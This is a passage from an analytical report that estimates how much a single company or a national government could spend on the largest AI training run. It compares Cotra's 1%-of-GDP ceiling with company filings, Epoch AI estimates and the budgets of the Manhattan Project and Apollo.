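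Epoch AI then estimated that the final training runs for the models OpenAI released or announced between the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025 cost about $500 million, a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute. GPT-4.5 accounted for most of this, and its run took about 6% of OpenAI's total compute spending. The rest of the research and development spending went on uses such as running smaller experiments, generating training data and training models that OpenAI never released.

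Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, checked whether OpenAI was unusual by using the stock-market filings of two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. They estimated the cost of each final run from its FLOP, the chips' speed, the fraction of that speed the developer achieved and the hourly rent.

| Developer | Compute spending on research and development | Share for final runs |
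|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Denain and Wu suggest that a developer behind the frontier can learn from others which ideas work, skip some experiments and put more of its budget into the final training run. This explanation fits MiniMax but not Z.ai. MiniMax's higher share for final training also depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for one video model. Without that estimate, the share falls to about 12%. Three companies are too few to establish a rule, but all three spent much more on working out what to train than on the final training.

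The split of compute spending between research and serving users also varies. In Epoch AI's breakdown of Anthropic's 2025 spending, $4.1 billion went to compute for research and development and $2.7 billion to inference. Research and development therefore took about 60% of the compute spending, compared with nearly three-quarters at OpenAI in 2024.

A yearly budget can move in the opposite direction from the cost of a run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less computation for the final run of GPT-5, its main release of 2025, than for GPT-4.5. Over the same period, its spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion, so a forecaster who tracked only the largest run would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI was spending less.

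Total budgets have since grown faster than the cost of runs. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that this spending has grown fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute spending in 2026. If Astra's final run cost between $500 million and $1.5 billion, it used 1% to 3% of that amount, well below GPT-4.5's 6%.

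These shares describe companies that have products to run and many ideas to test. A funder who thought transformative AI was one run away could stop most other work, but the length of the run would still limit how much it could spend on it. If compute spending is steady over the year, a three-month run on all of a funder's hardware costs a quarter of the yearly budget. For OpenAI in 2026 that would be about $12 billion, roughly ten times the likely cost of Astra.

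### What 1% of GDP allows under each measure

The table shows the largest three-month run that the ceiling's 2025 value of $240 billion supports, depending on what the money has to cover.

| What 1% of GDP has to cover | Largest run | Times smaller than in Cotra's model |
|---|---|---|
| The amortised cost of the run | $240 billion | 1 |
| A programme that rents its hardware | $24–120 billion | 2–10 |
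| A year's compute spending, all of it on the run for three months | $60 billion | 4 |
| The purchase price of the cluster | $13–21 billion | 11–18 |
| A year's compute spending, at OpenAI's 2024 share | $14 billion | 17 |
| A year's compute spending, at OpenAI's likely 2026 share | $2–7 billion | 30–100 |

The range for a programme is Cotra's estimate that a whole project costs two to ten times as much as its final run. Data from Cottier and colleagues support this. They estimated that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the computation of the final run, and that staff account for 29% to 49% of the total cost in the four projects they examined. Together, these figures put the total at roughly two to eight times the cost of the final run.

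That range assumes the programme pays only for the hardware time it uses. A government that built its own cluster for a single project and had no later use for it would pay the full purchase price, and the hardware time used in its run would be worth at least 11 to 18 times less than the sum it set aside. It could avoid much of that cost by borrowing or pooling clusters that companies already own.

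A three-month run with an amortised cost of $240 billion would need a cluster worth $2.7 trillion to $4.3 trillion, or 11% to 18% of US GDP. All AI companies together are approaching $1 trillion a year in capital expenditure, according to Epoch AI, so the cluster would cost about three to five years of the industry's investment at that rate. Cotra's ceiling therefore allows much more spending than "1% of GDP" suggests, unless the funder can use hardware that others have bought or that will earn revenue after the run.

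## The ceiling if one company pays

No company could buy a cluster worth 11% to 18% of US GDP, but the largest ones are on course to invest close to 1% of GDP a year. How much one of them would spend on a single training run depends on whether it would first run out of money or conclude that a larger run would not pay for itself.

### What the largest companies spend

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) equates nearly $1 trillion a year of AI capital expenditure with 3% of US GDP. This implies a GDP of about $33 trillion in 2026 dollars, so 1% is about $330 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects the guidance for 2026 that the four largest spenders gave after their third-quarter results. The table compares this guidance with the compute spending of the two leading independent developers.

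| Company | Measure | Amount | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Capital expenditure, 2026 | $220 billion | 0.67% |
| Alphabet | Capital expenditure, 2026 | $195–205 billion | 0.61% |
| Microsoft | Capital expenditure, 2026 | $170 billion | 0.52% |
| Meta | Capital expenditure, 2026 | $135–145 billion | 0.42% |
| All four | Capital expenditure, 2026 | $720–740 billion | 2.2% |
| OpenAI | Compute spending, 2026 | $50 billion | 0.15% |
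| Anthropic | Compute spending, third quarter of 2026 × 4 | $40 billion | 0.12% |

Adding the developers' spending to the capital expenditure would count some of the same hardware twice, because OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing power from companies such as Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft. Capital expenditure also includes spending unrelated to AI. Amazon spent $79 billion in the third quarter, counting new finance leases, but only $51 billion of that was for its cloud business. A year at that pace would be 0.95% of GDP for the whole company and 0.62% for the cloud business.

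None of the four companies has published a spending figure for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will likely spend a combined $1 trillion, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies will spend more than $1 trillion in 2027 if the trend continues. If Amazon kept its present share of a $1 trillion total for the four, it would spend about $300 billion, or 0.9% of 2026 GDP.

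The developers spend less, but their spending is growing faster. OpenAI's $50 billion is roughly three times the $16 billion it spent in 2025. Anthropic spent nearly five times as much on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 as it did a year earlier, according to Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026). If OpenAI's spending tripled each year and Anthropic's quadrupled, each would reach 1% of GDP in early 2028.

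That extrapolation is probably too fast. Epoch AI estimates that the two developers used only 15% to 20% of the world's working AI computation at the end of 2025, so they could grow by taking a larger share. Once they hold most of it, they can grow only as fast as the industry adds capacity. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would then require capital expenditure to more than double every year from a base of perhaps $1 trillion, which would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

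### How much concentration a 1% run would need

Hadshar objected to Cotra's ceiling on the grounds that a company could spend 1% of GDP only if wealth became far more concentrated. If this is a claim about a company's total investment, it now looks weak, because Amazon already invests two-thirds of that amount and would reach 1% with one more year of 50% growth. The industry as a whole passed 1% some time ago.

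The objection still has force when applied to a single training run, which is what Cotra's ceiling limits. If the final run for GPT-6 Astra cost about $1 billion, near the middle of the plausible range, that was 0.003% of GDP. A run at the ceiling would cost 330 times as much.

The company's yearly compute spending would have to be larger still:

| How the company uses its hardware | Yearly compute spending needed for a 1% run |
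|---|---|
| All of it on the run for nine months | 1.3% of GDP |
| 60% of it on the run for nine months | 2.2% of GDP |
| All of it on the run for three months | 4% of GDP |
| 6% of the year's computation on the run, as for GPT-4.5 | 17% of GDP |

The 60% is roughly the share Anthropic devoted to research and development in 2025. A company that kept serving its customers and gave all its research hardware to one nine-month run would therefore need about 2.2% of GDP a year. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together invest that much in 2026. Hadshar's condition therefore amounts to one company having the combined investment budget of those four, which is demanding but far from absurd.

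However, the condition is more about control over investment than about wealth. A company with outside shareholders spends money that belongs to many people, so a single firm can invest 1% of GDP without any person or family becoming much richer. How much it can spend depends on its earnings and on how much investors and lenders will provide.

### A ceiling from the company's means

The means-based ceiling is a short formula:

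largest run = (operating cash flow + outside capital) × share of compute spending that goes to the run

Operating cash flow is the cash a business generates before it invests any. Amazon's was $148.5 billion over the twelve months to March 2026, according to The Next Web (2026), or 0.45% of GDP. Even all of that would not cover Amazon's 2026 plans.

Outside capital is harder to estimate, but several companies raised very large sums in 2026. Alphabet raised $85 billion in equity, according to The Decoder. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, raised $85.7 billion when it listed its shares in June, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors in May and about $119.5 billion in November from its initial public offering (IPO) and a private share sale alongside it. Together, Anthropic's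 May and November fundraising came to about $184.5 billion, or 12% of the company's value of roughly $1.5 trillion.

Anthropic's fundraising is a useful check on Cotra's guess that a company might borrow 10% to 50% of its market value for one risky project. Within one year, Anthropic raised a sum at the low end of that range, although it sold shares instead of borrowing and did not raise the money for a single run.

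A company with Amazon's cash flow that could raise as much as Alphabet did would have about $234 billion, or 0.7% of GDP. If it could raise as much as Anthropic did, it would have $333 billion, or 1%. One percent of GDP is therefore a reasonable central estimate of what the best-funded company could spend in a year on all its computation. This is slightly high because Amazon also has to pay for warehouses, but operating cash flow is growing much faster than the economy.

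Anthropic's own accounts give a similar figure. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports from the company's filing that it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. With the November proceeds, that makes about $266 billion, or 0.8% of GDP. Anthropic can spend this money only once, and it has already committed to spending more than three times as much, $895.4 billion, mostly on computation and infrastructure. Spread evenly over five to ten years, these commitments would cost $90 billion to $180 billion a year, or 0.3% to 0.5% of GDP, so Anthropic is counting on much higher revenue to pay for them.

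That revenue is growing quickly. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and its compute bill was 58% of sales. OpenAI has depended more on its investors. It had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Its revenue did not cover its $16 billion compute bill. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's revenue at over $40 billion a year by August 2026, still less than it planned to spend on compute that year.

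Lenders have also advanced money against revenue that a developer does not yet have. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic, under a plan that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. The borrowers were separate companies that own the equipment and lease it out, so Anthropic did not need the purchase price in cash. But most of the lenders wanted a stronger company to back the deal. Broadcom, which profits from the sale of the chips, backed $30 billion of the $34.5 billion lent for them. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without that protection and charged 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest protected part.

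Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on developers' growth, which seems right for sums of this size. But $50 billion is less than 0.17% of GDP, and the deal is better evidence of what Anthropic and Broadcom could borrow together than of what Anthropic could borrow alone.

The last part of the formula is the share of the year's computation that goes to the largest run. It applies directly to the company's yearly budget only if the company uses up hardware about as fast as it buys it, which is not the case at present. When purchases grow by 70% a year and hardware lasts five years, the hardware cost charged to a year is a little under half of that year's purchases. But the ceiling is the level at which spending no longer grows faster than the economy, and by then the yearly hardware cost should be close to yearly purchases.

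The largest run could plausibly take from 6% of a company's yearly budget, as GPT-4.5 did, to 45%. A company that put all of its research hardware, or 60% of its total hardware, into one run would use 15% of the budget in three months or 45% at the nine-month limit. With a yearly budget of $330 billion, the largest run would cost about $20 billion at 6%, $50 billion at 15% or $150 billion at 45%.

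The 15% share fits the ceiling best. A company that thought transformative AI was within reach would have good reason to suspend its other research for a few months. Suspending it for most of a year would be harder to justify, because the company would learn nothing from smaller experiments in that time while its rivals continued theirs.

### Outside capital in the autumn of 2026

The budget of 1% of GDP relies on outside investors for about half the money, and they are becoming more important. Epoch AI fitted trends to the accounts of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle from 2023 to early 2026 and found that their operating cash flow was growing by about 23% a year and their capital expenditure by about 70%. On those trends, the five companies' combined capital expenditure would overtake their combined cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, though Alphabet would reach that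 point in early 2027 and Meta later that year.

Fitzgerald reports that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all spent more cash than they generated in the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet's shortfall of $9.1 billion was partly due to a European fine and a large purchase of inventory, so it may not recur right away. Still, the four largest spenders had $62 billion in cash left over for the twelve months, down from $209 billion the year before. If their capital expenditure keeps growing faster than their cash flow, they will soon have to fund most of the increase from other sources.

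Investors' mood therefore matters more to the ceiling than it did in 2020, and the fall in AI shares during the autumn tested it. An index of chip makers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (2026). *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* (Herrera, 2026) reports that investors also marked down Amazon, an established company, in late October even though its cloud business was growing.

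Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 a share, above the range it had proposed. Two days later, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had sold 1.127 billion shares for $93.5 billion, including all the extra shares its underwriters had an option to buy. Another $26 billion came from seven technology companies through the private sale, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic closes US$ 93.5 billion IPO and shares fall 8.5%* (2026), so more than a fifth of the combined total came from within the industry. The shares fell 8.5% on their second day of trading.

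The sell-off reduced the amount Anthropic raised. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) notes that Anthropic had earlier been expected to be valued at $2 trillion, and that OpenAI had lowered the valuation it was seeking to $1.25 trillion. Anthropic sold about 8% of itself in November. The same 8% would have raised roughly $160 billion at a $2 trillion valuation, so the lower price cost it about $40 billion, or 0.12% of GDP. On this evidence, a fall of that size reduces a yearly budget of 1% of GDP by roughly an eighth, but the company can still raise capital.

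Spending plans had hardly changed by the end of October. The top of the four companies' combined guidance fell by $5 billion, because Microsoft was waiting for late deliveries from suppliers of data-centre capacity. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors, "We can fund this plan." These steady plans are only weak evidence that spending can withstand a longer slump, because the companies gave their guidance before share prices fell in November, and long contracts make it hard for them to cut back quickly. Alphabet alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September. If share prices stayed low, the effect would more likely appear in the contracts that companies sign in 2027 and 2028.

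If the company could no longer raise outside capital, it would have to rely on its own operating cash flow. Amazon's was 0.45% of GDP in the year to March 2026, and another year of growth at 23% would raise it to about 0.55%. A yearly budget of 0.5% of GDP is therefore a sensible low estimate.

### A ceiling from the expected return

A company with enough money might still decline to spend it. Cotra suggested working out what a rational firm would invest but did not do the calculation. A simple version is

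break-even budget = V × s × p

where V is the present value of the extra output that transformative AI creates before rivals catch up, s is the share of that output the company keeps as profit, and p is the chance that the project succeeds. At the break-even budget the company expects neither a gain nor a loss beyond its normal return, so this is the most it should ever pay.

V follows from Cotra's definition of transformative AI, under which the world economy doubles every 2.5 years instead of every 25. If gross world product is G at the start and the company's lead lasts T years, then

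V = G × ∫₀ᵀ (2^(t/2.5) − 2^(t/25)) × (1 + r)^−(t+2) dt

The bracket with the two powers of 2 is the extra output at time *t*, as a multiple of G. The last factor discounts it at a yearly rate *r*, and the 2 in the exponent allows for a two-year delay between paying for the project and earning anything from it.

The inputs below are assumptions, apart from a G of $120 trillion, which is roughly the current figure. In the central case the lead lasts two years, the company keeps 5% of the extra output, the project has a 10% chance of success and investors want a return of 15% a year. V is then about $46 trillion, and the break-even budget is 5% × 10% of that, or $230 billion. That is 0.7% of US GDP. Changing one input at a time gives a very wide spread:

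| Input | Pessimistic | Central | Optimistic | Break-even budget | Ratio of highest to lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead over rivals | 4 months | 2 years | 5 years | $6 billion to $1.5 trillion | 240 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 10% | 50% | $46 billion to $1.2 trillion | 25 |
| Share kept as profit | 1% | 5% | 20% | $46 billion to $930 billion | 20 |
| Required return | 30% | 15% | 8% | $154 billion to $286 billion | 1.9 |

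The company's profit depends mostly on how long its lead lasts, because faster growth takes time to add up. After four months the world economy would be only 9% larger than without transformative AI, but after five years it would be about three and a half times as large.

Current evidence suggests that leads are short. *The Epoch Brief* reports that since January 2026 the best downloadable models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months. With a lead that short, a company could justify spending only $6 billion on transformative AI, even though others would soon gain enormously from it. A transformative model might lengthen its owner's lead by speeding up research, but rivals a few months behind would soon have the same help.

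Competition also reduces the share of extra output a company can keep. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of $105 billion a year in August 2026, less than 0.1% of gross world product, and profit is a small part of that. Even the company that built the model would be extraordinarily successful if it kept 5% of the world's extra output.

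The formula also omits one consideration that raises the ceiling and one that lowers it. A run that fails to produce transformative AI may still produce a model that sells well, which is how developers justify the runs they pay for now. These potential sales keep the ceiling from falling to $6 billion even if leads are short. But a company could also wait a year and buy the same computation for perhaps 30% less. Fear of losing the lead discourages waiting, but less so if the lead would last only four months.

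Cotra expected available capital to limit spending before the expected return did. On the central assumptions, this holds only for leads longer than about two years and five months, when the break-even budget exceeds 1% of GDP. For a five-year lead, the break-even budget would be far more than any company could raise. For a lead of a year or less, the expected return is the tighter limit.

The break-even budget has to cover the whole project, so dividing it by Cotra's overhead factor of two to ten leaves $23 billion to $115 billion for the training run. The means-based estimate of $50 billion falls within that range. This is reassuring, but it provides little confirmation because one input can change the result by a factor of 240.

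### Low, central and high ceilings

The yearly budgets and the shares for the largest run combine into three cases for a single company, all in 2026 dollars:

| Case | Yearly compute spending | Share for the largest run | Ceiling for one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5% of GDP ($165 billion) | 6% | 0.03% of GDP ($10 billion) |
| Central | 1% of GDP ($330 billion) | 15% | 0.15% of GDP ($50 billion) |
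| High | 2% of GDP ($660 billion) | 45% | 0.9% of GDP ($300 billion) |

In the low case, the company relies on its own cash flow and keeps dividing its compute as OpenAI did in 2024. In the high case, it invests almost as much as the present four companies combined and gives most of its research hardware to one run for nine months. Such a commitment would be rational only if the company expected a long lead or was very confident of success. The low case combines low values for every factor and the high case combines high ones, so the true ceiling is more likely to lie near the middle than at either extreme.

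Cotra's reasoning about company finances produced a similar range. A $100 billion run in 2040 would be 0.27% of that year's GDP in the model, and the low and high ends of the estimate would be 0.04% and 0.8%. The 1% ceiling is above the high case for a company and more than six times the central one.

These percentages could rise over time. If Amazon's operating cash flow kept growing by 23% a year while GDP grew by 5% in current dollars, the cash flow would reach 1% of GDP in about 2031 and 2% in about 2035, without any outside capital. Few companies of that size have grown so fast for so long. But a forecaster who expects AI revenue to make such growth possible should start a company's ceiling near the central case and let it rise towards the high case over the next decade.

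## The ceiling if a state pays

A government can raise far more money than any company, as US defence spending shows. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $1,073 billion for the year and puts the defence budget at 3.22% of GDP. A programme costing 1% of GDP, or $330 billion a year, would cost a little under a third as much as defence. A government also does not have to earn the money back, so it is less constrained by the short leads that limit what a company can rationally spend.

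The US government could clearly afford 1% of GDP, then, but how much it would choose to spend is harder to estimate. The best evidence is what it has spent on comparable projects.

### What the Manhattan Project and Apollo cost

The table's costs and peak-year shares come from Stine (2009), *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a US Congressional Research Service report that compares the two programmes. The totals as a share of one year's GDP are based on a GDP of about $230 billion for 1945 and $815 billion for 1966.

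| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost, in dollars of the time | $2.2 billion | $19.4 billion |
| Duration | 5 fiscal years | 14 fiscal years |
| Total cost as a share of one year's GDP | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Average yearly cost | 0.2% of GDP | 0.2% of GDP |
| Peak-year cost | 0.4% of GDP | 0.4% of GDP |
| Peak-year share of federal spending | 1.0% | 2.2% |

Published shares of GDP differ partly because some writers give a project's total cost and others its peak year. For Apollo, they also differ on what to count. According to the Congressional Research Service, Apollo received $3.0 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion in fiscal 1966, the peak year. NASA as a whole therefore received about 0.6% of GDP. Epoch AI uses 0.8%, which implies a NASA budget of about $6 billion, so the figure probably reflects a broader measure of the agency's spending. Another NASA estimate puts Apollo's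 total cost at $25.4 billion instead of $19.4 billion, perhaps because it includes later missions that reused Apollo spacecraft.

The programmes reach 1% of GDP only when their costs are added up across years. In any single year, each cost less than 0.5% of GDP, and even the broadest count of NASA's spending stays below 1%. Cotra's ceiling allows the funder to spend 1% of GDP on one training run in every year after the ceiling binds, which is well beyond what these precedents support.

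The budgets also covered many different things. The Manhattan Project built uranium enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, plutonium reactors at Hanford and a weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. Apollo's largest item was the Saturn V rocket, at $6.4 billion over the programme. The rest went on spacecraft, lunar modules, flight operations and other work across 17 missions. The closest equivalent to the price of a training run might be the cost of one mission. Dividing Apollo's total by 17 gives $1.1 billion, or 0.14% of GDP in 1966, including a share of all the development work.

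The precedents support Cotra more on how fast spending can rise. Congress agreed to fund Apollo in 1961, and its budget peaked five years later. The Manhattan Project's managers first expected to spend $148 million between 1942 and 1944, but the project eventually cost 15 times as much. A state evidently does not need the long, gradual increase that Cotra based on company budgets. But spending on both programmes fell quickly after the peak, whereas Cotra's ceiling keeps rising with GDP until 2100.

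Cotra's two precedents also pose a selection problem, because the government spent unusually large amounts on them in a single year. Stine's comparison includes a third programme, federal research on energy technology from 1974 to 2008. President Carter said in 1977 that the energy problem was the greatest challenge the country would face apart from preventing war. The research cost more in total than either precedent, after inflation, but the spending was spread over 35 years and peaked at 0.1% of GDP. This supports Hadshar's view that the two precedents are closer to an upper bound than to a median. A yearly budget of 0.4% of GDP is a fair estimate for a state that treats AI as the United States treated the bomb or the Moon landing, but many states that called AI a priority would spend less.

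### Epoch AI's estimate of a national project

In July 2025, Berg and Ho calculated for Epoch AI what such a budget could buy (*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*). They assumed, but did not predict, that the US government would start the project, bring private companies' AI hardware under it and raise investment in computation to the historical peak share of GDP.

At the Manhattan Project's 0.4% of GDP, the budget would have been about $122 billion a year in 2025. Berg and Ho used NASA's 0.8%, or $244 billion, for three years. The rest of the calculation is a chain of multiplications:

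| Step | Assumption | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | 0.8% of GDP | $244 billion |
| Part spent on hardware | 80% | $195 billion |
| Three years of purchases, with chips improving 30% a year | × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) | $779 billion at first-year prices |
| Price-performance of an H100 | 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar | 1.7 × 10²² FLOP per second |
| 8-bit arithmetic in place of 16-bit | × 2 | 3.4 × 10²² FLOP per second |
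| Part of peak speed achieved | 40% | 1.4 × 10²² FLOP per second |
| Length of the run | 100 days | 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

The result is more than 5,000 times the computation of GPT-4 and about 300 times that of Grok 3, xAI's model from early 2025 and the largest known at the time.

As Cotra's model measures cost, this run is much cheaper than the budget suggests. The project would buy $586 billion of hardware over three years and use it for 100 days. If the hardware lasts three years, the amortised cost is $54 billion, or about $55 billion with energy. That is 0.18% of GDP, less than a fifth of Cotra's ceiling, even though the programme spends 0.8% of GDP every year.

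Berg and Ho also made a second estimate, based on the chips that US buyers were already likely to purchase. They took the data-centre revenue of NVIDIA, the leading AI chip designer, multiplied it by the US share of the world's AI computation and allowed for four years of depreciation. This gave a stock of chips worth about $99 billion in 2025. Extending the trend added about $230 billion of hardware a year, for a total equivalent to 27 million H100 chips by the end of 2027. They calculated that this stock could do 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days.

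The two results are closer when they rest on the same assumptions. Under the first route's assumptions about arithmetic and achieved speed, 27 million H100s would do about 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days, not 3 × 10²⁹. Berg and Ho's headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ is a reasonable summary of both routes.

Berg and Ho then checked whether the country could power so much hardware at one site, which is harder than spreading the run over several. They estimated that the site would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption of 5.7, and that enough generators would cost about $8 billion, a small part of the budget. Developers planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027. The government could speed up delivery by using the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its own orders ahead of other customers'.

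The 7.4-gigawatt estimate may be too low. It equals 0.27 kilowatts for each H100's worth of computation, compared with about 1.4 for an actual H100 at full power with its cooling. Newer chips use less energy per operation, but Berg and Ho also list 40% utilisation among their power assumptions. If they reduced their power estimate in proportion, they reduced it too much, because a chip running at 40% of its peak speed still draws most of its normal power. Without that reduction, the project would need about 18 gigawatts, twice the planned gas capacity, and would probably have to use several sites or wait longer for power.

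Berg and Ho concluded that the project would put computation about two years ahead of its trend, but this holds only for the higher of their estimates. If the largest training run grows fourfold a year from Grok 3's 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in February 2025, it would reach about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP at the end of 2027. A run of 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would then be 15 months ahead of that trend, one of 2 × 10²⁹ about 19 months, and one of 3 × 10²⁹ nearly two years.

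These leads also assume that engineers could use the hardware as soon as it was ready. Berg and Ho caution that a developer normally works up to a much larger run through smaller experiments and trial runs. GPT-4.5's training run took longer and needed more human effort than expected, although it was a much smaller step than a national project would attempt.

### New money and pooled hardware

A national project would add public money and pool hardware that competing companies now use separately. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would multiply the computation available to the largest project by four or five, which they equate with about one year of progress.

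Their second route implies that nearly all of the gain comes from pooling. The companies were already on course to buy about $230 billion of hardware a year, slightly more than the $195 billion the public budget would cover. If the state made those purchases instead, the country would have no more hardware than before, but the run would still be about nine times larger than the trend. Pooling would contribute a factor of four or five, and giving the whole pool to one run for 100 days would contribute the remaining factor of two.

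Private investment has since grown far beyond that projection. Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers* reports a Moody's estimate that the six largest US cloud and AI companies will invest more than $785 billion in 2026. This is 2.4% of GDP, six times Apollo's peak share and three times Epoch AI's figure for all of NASA. Some of the money pays for things other than AI, but the share would still be larger than both even if a large part of the spending were excluded.

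Almost no private customers wanted what NASA was buying, so nearly all of its spending added to what the country would otherwise have spent on reaching the Moon. Public money for AI would enter a market where companies already spend several times as much. At 0.8% of GDP, a US project would have $264 billion in 2026, which would make it a slightly larger buyer than Amazon and raise the combined total by about a third.

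The capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a third more hardware is equivalent to only about three months of growth, and four or five times as much is equivalent to 14 to 16 months. Public money could matter more if private investment fell, for example after a long slump in AI shares. A government could then keep buying hardware when companies could no longer raise capital, although this would maintain the trend rather than put the country ahead of it.

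The gain from pooling has probably not shrunk in the same way. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each used, on average, only 7.5% to 10% of the world's working AI computation. A project that controlled half of the world's total would have five to seven times that average. The gain would be smaller relative to Google or another company with more hardware of its own.

Companies use much of their hardware to serve customers, and every chip that the state pooled for its training run would stop doing that work. A government could compensate the owners, but its budget would not include the loss to everyone who relied on the services, and that loss would grow as AI became more useful. Partial pooling is therefore more plausible than a complete takeover, at least outside a war.

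### When more money buys no more chips

Berg and Ho set aside the effect a huge new buyer would have on prices. Cotra's formula also leaves this effect out, which is reasonable for a single company with a small share of the market, but a state spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year would change the price it pays.

Suppose the companies keep spending $785 billion and the state adds $264 billion. Total spending rises by 34%. The increase in hardware depends on the elasticity of supply, ε, which is the percentage by which output rises when the price rises by 1%. If ε is constant, then

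new output ÷ old output = 1.34^(ε ÷ (1 + ε))

If the elasticity of supply is zero, output stays the same and prices rise by the full 34%. If it is one, output and prices each rise by about 16%. The country would get 34% more hardware only if factories could expand without limit at a constant price.

Over a year or two the elasticity of supply is probably low, because chip factories and data centres take years to build. The rise in H100 rents during the first half of 2026 and Microsoft's wait for late data-centre deliveries both fit this. If supply were completely fixed, the state's $264 billion would buy a quarter of the new hardware, and the companies would get a quarter less than before. The state would have pooled part of the industry's hardware by outbidding the companies, but the country would have no more chips in total. Using the Defense Production Act to put the state's orders first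 would have much the same effect at a lower price.

Over five years or more, guaranteed public orders could persuade suppliers to build factories they would otherwise consider too risky. Extra money would then buy more computation after a delay. But Berg and Ho point out that a war over Taiwan, where NVIDIA's main manufacturer is based, might strengthen the case for a national project while making the chips for it much harder to obtain.

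A forecaster can allow for all this by adding a supply limit to the affordability side of the model:

affordable FLOP = min( S × P, K )

As before, S × P is the computation that the budget would buy, and K is the most computation that the available chips could do during the run. When K is smaller than S × P, raising the spending ceiling does not change the arrival date.

For the United States, K is already large. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA's 2026 output is equivalent to 23 million H100s, nearly as much as Berg and Ho expected all US buyers to own by the end of 2027. The count partly reflects very low-precision arithmetic, which developers may not be able to use throughout a training run, and some of the chips go to other countries. But hardware has clearly arrived faster than Berg and Ho's 2025 estimate assumed. Pooling it would produce a larger run than they calculated, and a fixed public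 budget would add proportionally less.

### What the ceiling allows for one run

The table shows the largest run that a US project could support, in 2026 dollars. As in Berg and Ho's calculation, 80% of the money goes to hardware. The run uses all the hardware under the state's control. Purchases have levelled off, so the country uses up hardware as fast as it buys it.

| What the state controls | Yearly spending | Three-month run | Nine-month run |
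|---|---|---|---|
| A budget at the peak share of either precedent, 0.4% of GDP | $132 billion | 0.08% of GDP ($26 billion) | 0.24% ($79 billion) |
| A budget at Epoch AI's share for NASA, 0.8% of GDP | $264 billion | 0.16% ($53 billion) | 0.48% ($158 billion) |
| The hardware of the six largest US companies | $785 billion | 0.48% ($157 billion) | 1.4% ($471 billion) |
| That hardware and a budget of 0.8% of GDP | $1,049 billion | 0.64% ($210 billion) | 1.9% ($629 billion) |

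Without pooling, a state that spent as much as NASA did at its height would have nearly the same ceiling as the central case for a single company, 0.15% of GDP. The state's yearly budget would be slightly smaller than the company's, but it could devote more of its hardware to the training run because it would have no customers to serve. Replacing the company with a state therefore changes the ceiling little if the state contributes only money.

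Pooling raises the ceiling about fourfold. To spend 1% of GDP on one run, the project in the last row would have to use all its hardware for nearly five months. A state could therefore reach the ceiling in Cotra's model, but mainly by controlling hardware that companies have paid for. Neither the Manhattan Project nor Apollo involved such control on a comparable scale.

Reasonable ceilings for a state are 0.08% of GDP in the low case, 0.16% in the central case and 0.64% in the high case. The high case assumes that supply has caught up with demand. It would be much too high for 2026, while purchases are still growing quickly.

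### What governments had committed by late 2026

No government was close to paying for such a project by itself, although China was planning on a similar scale relative to its economy.

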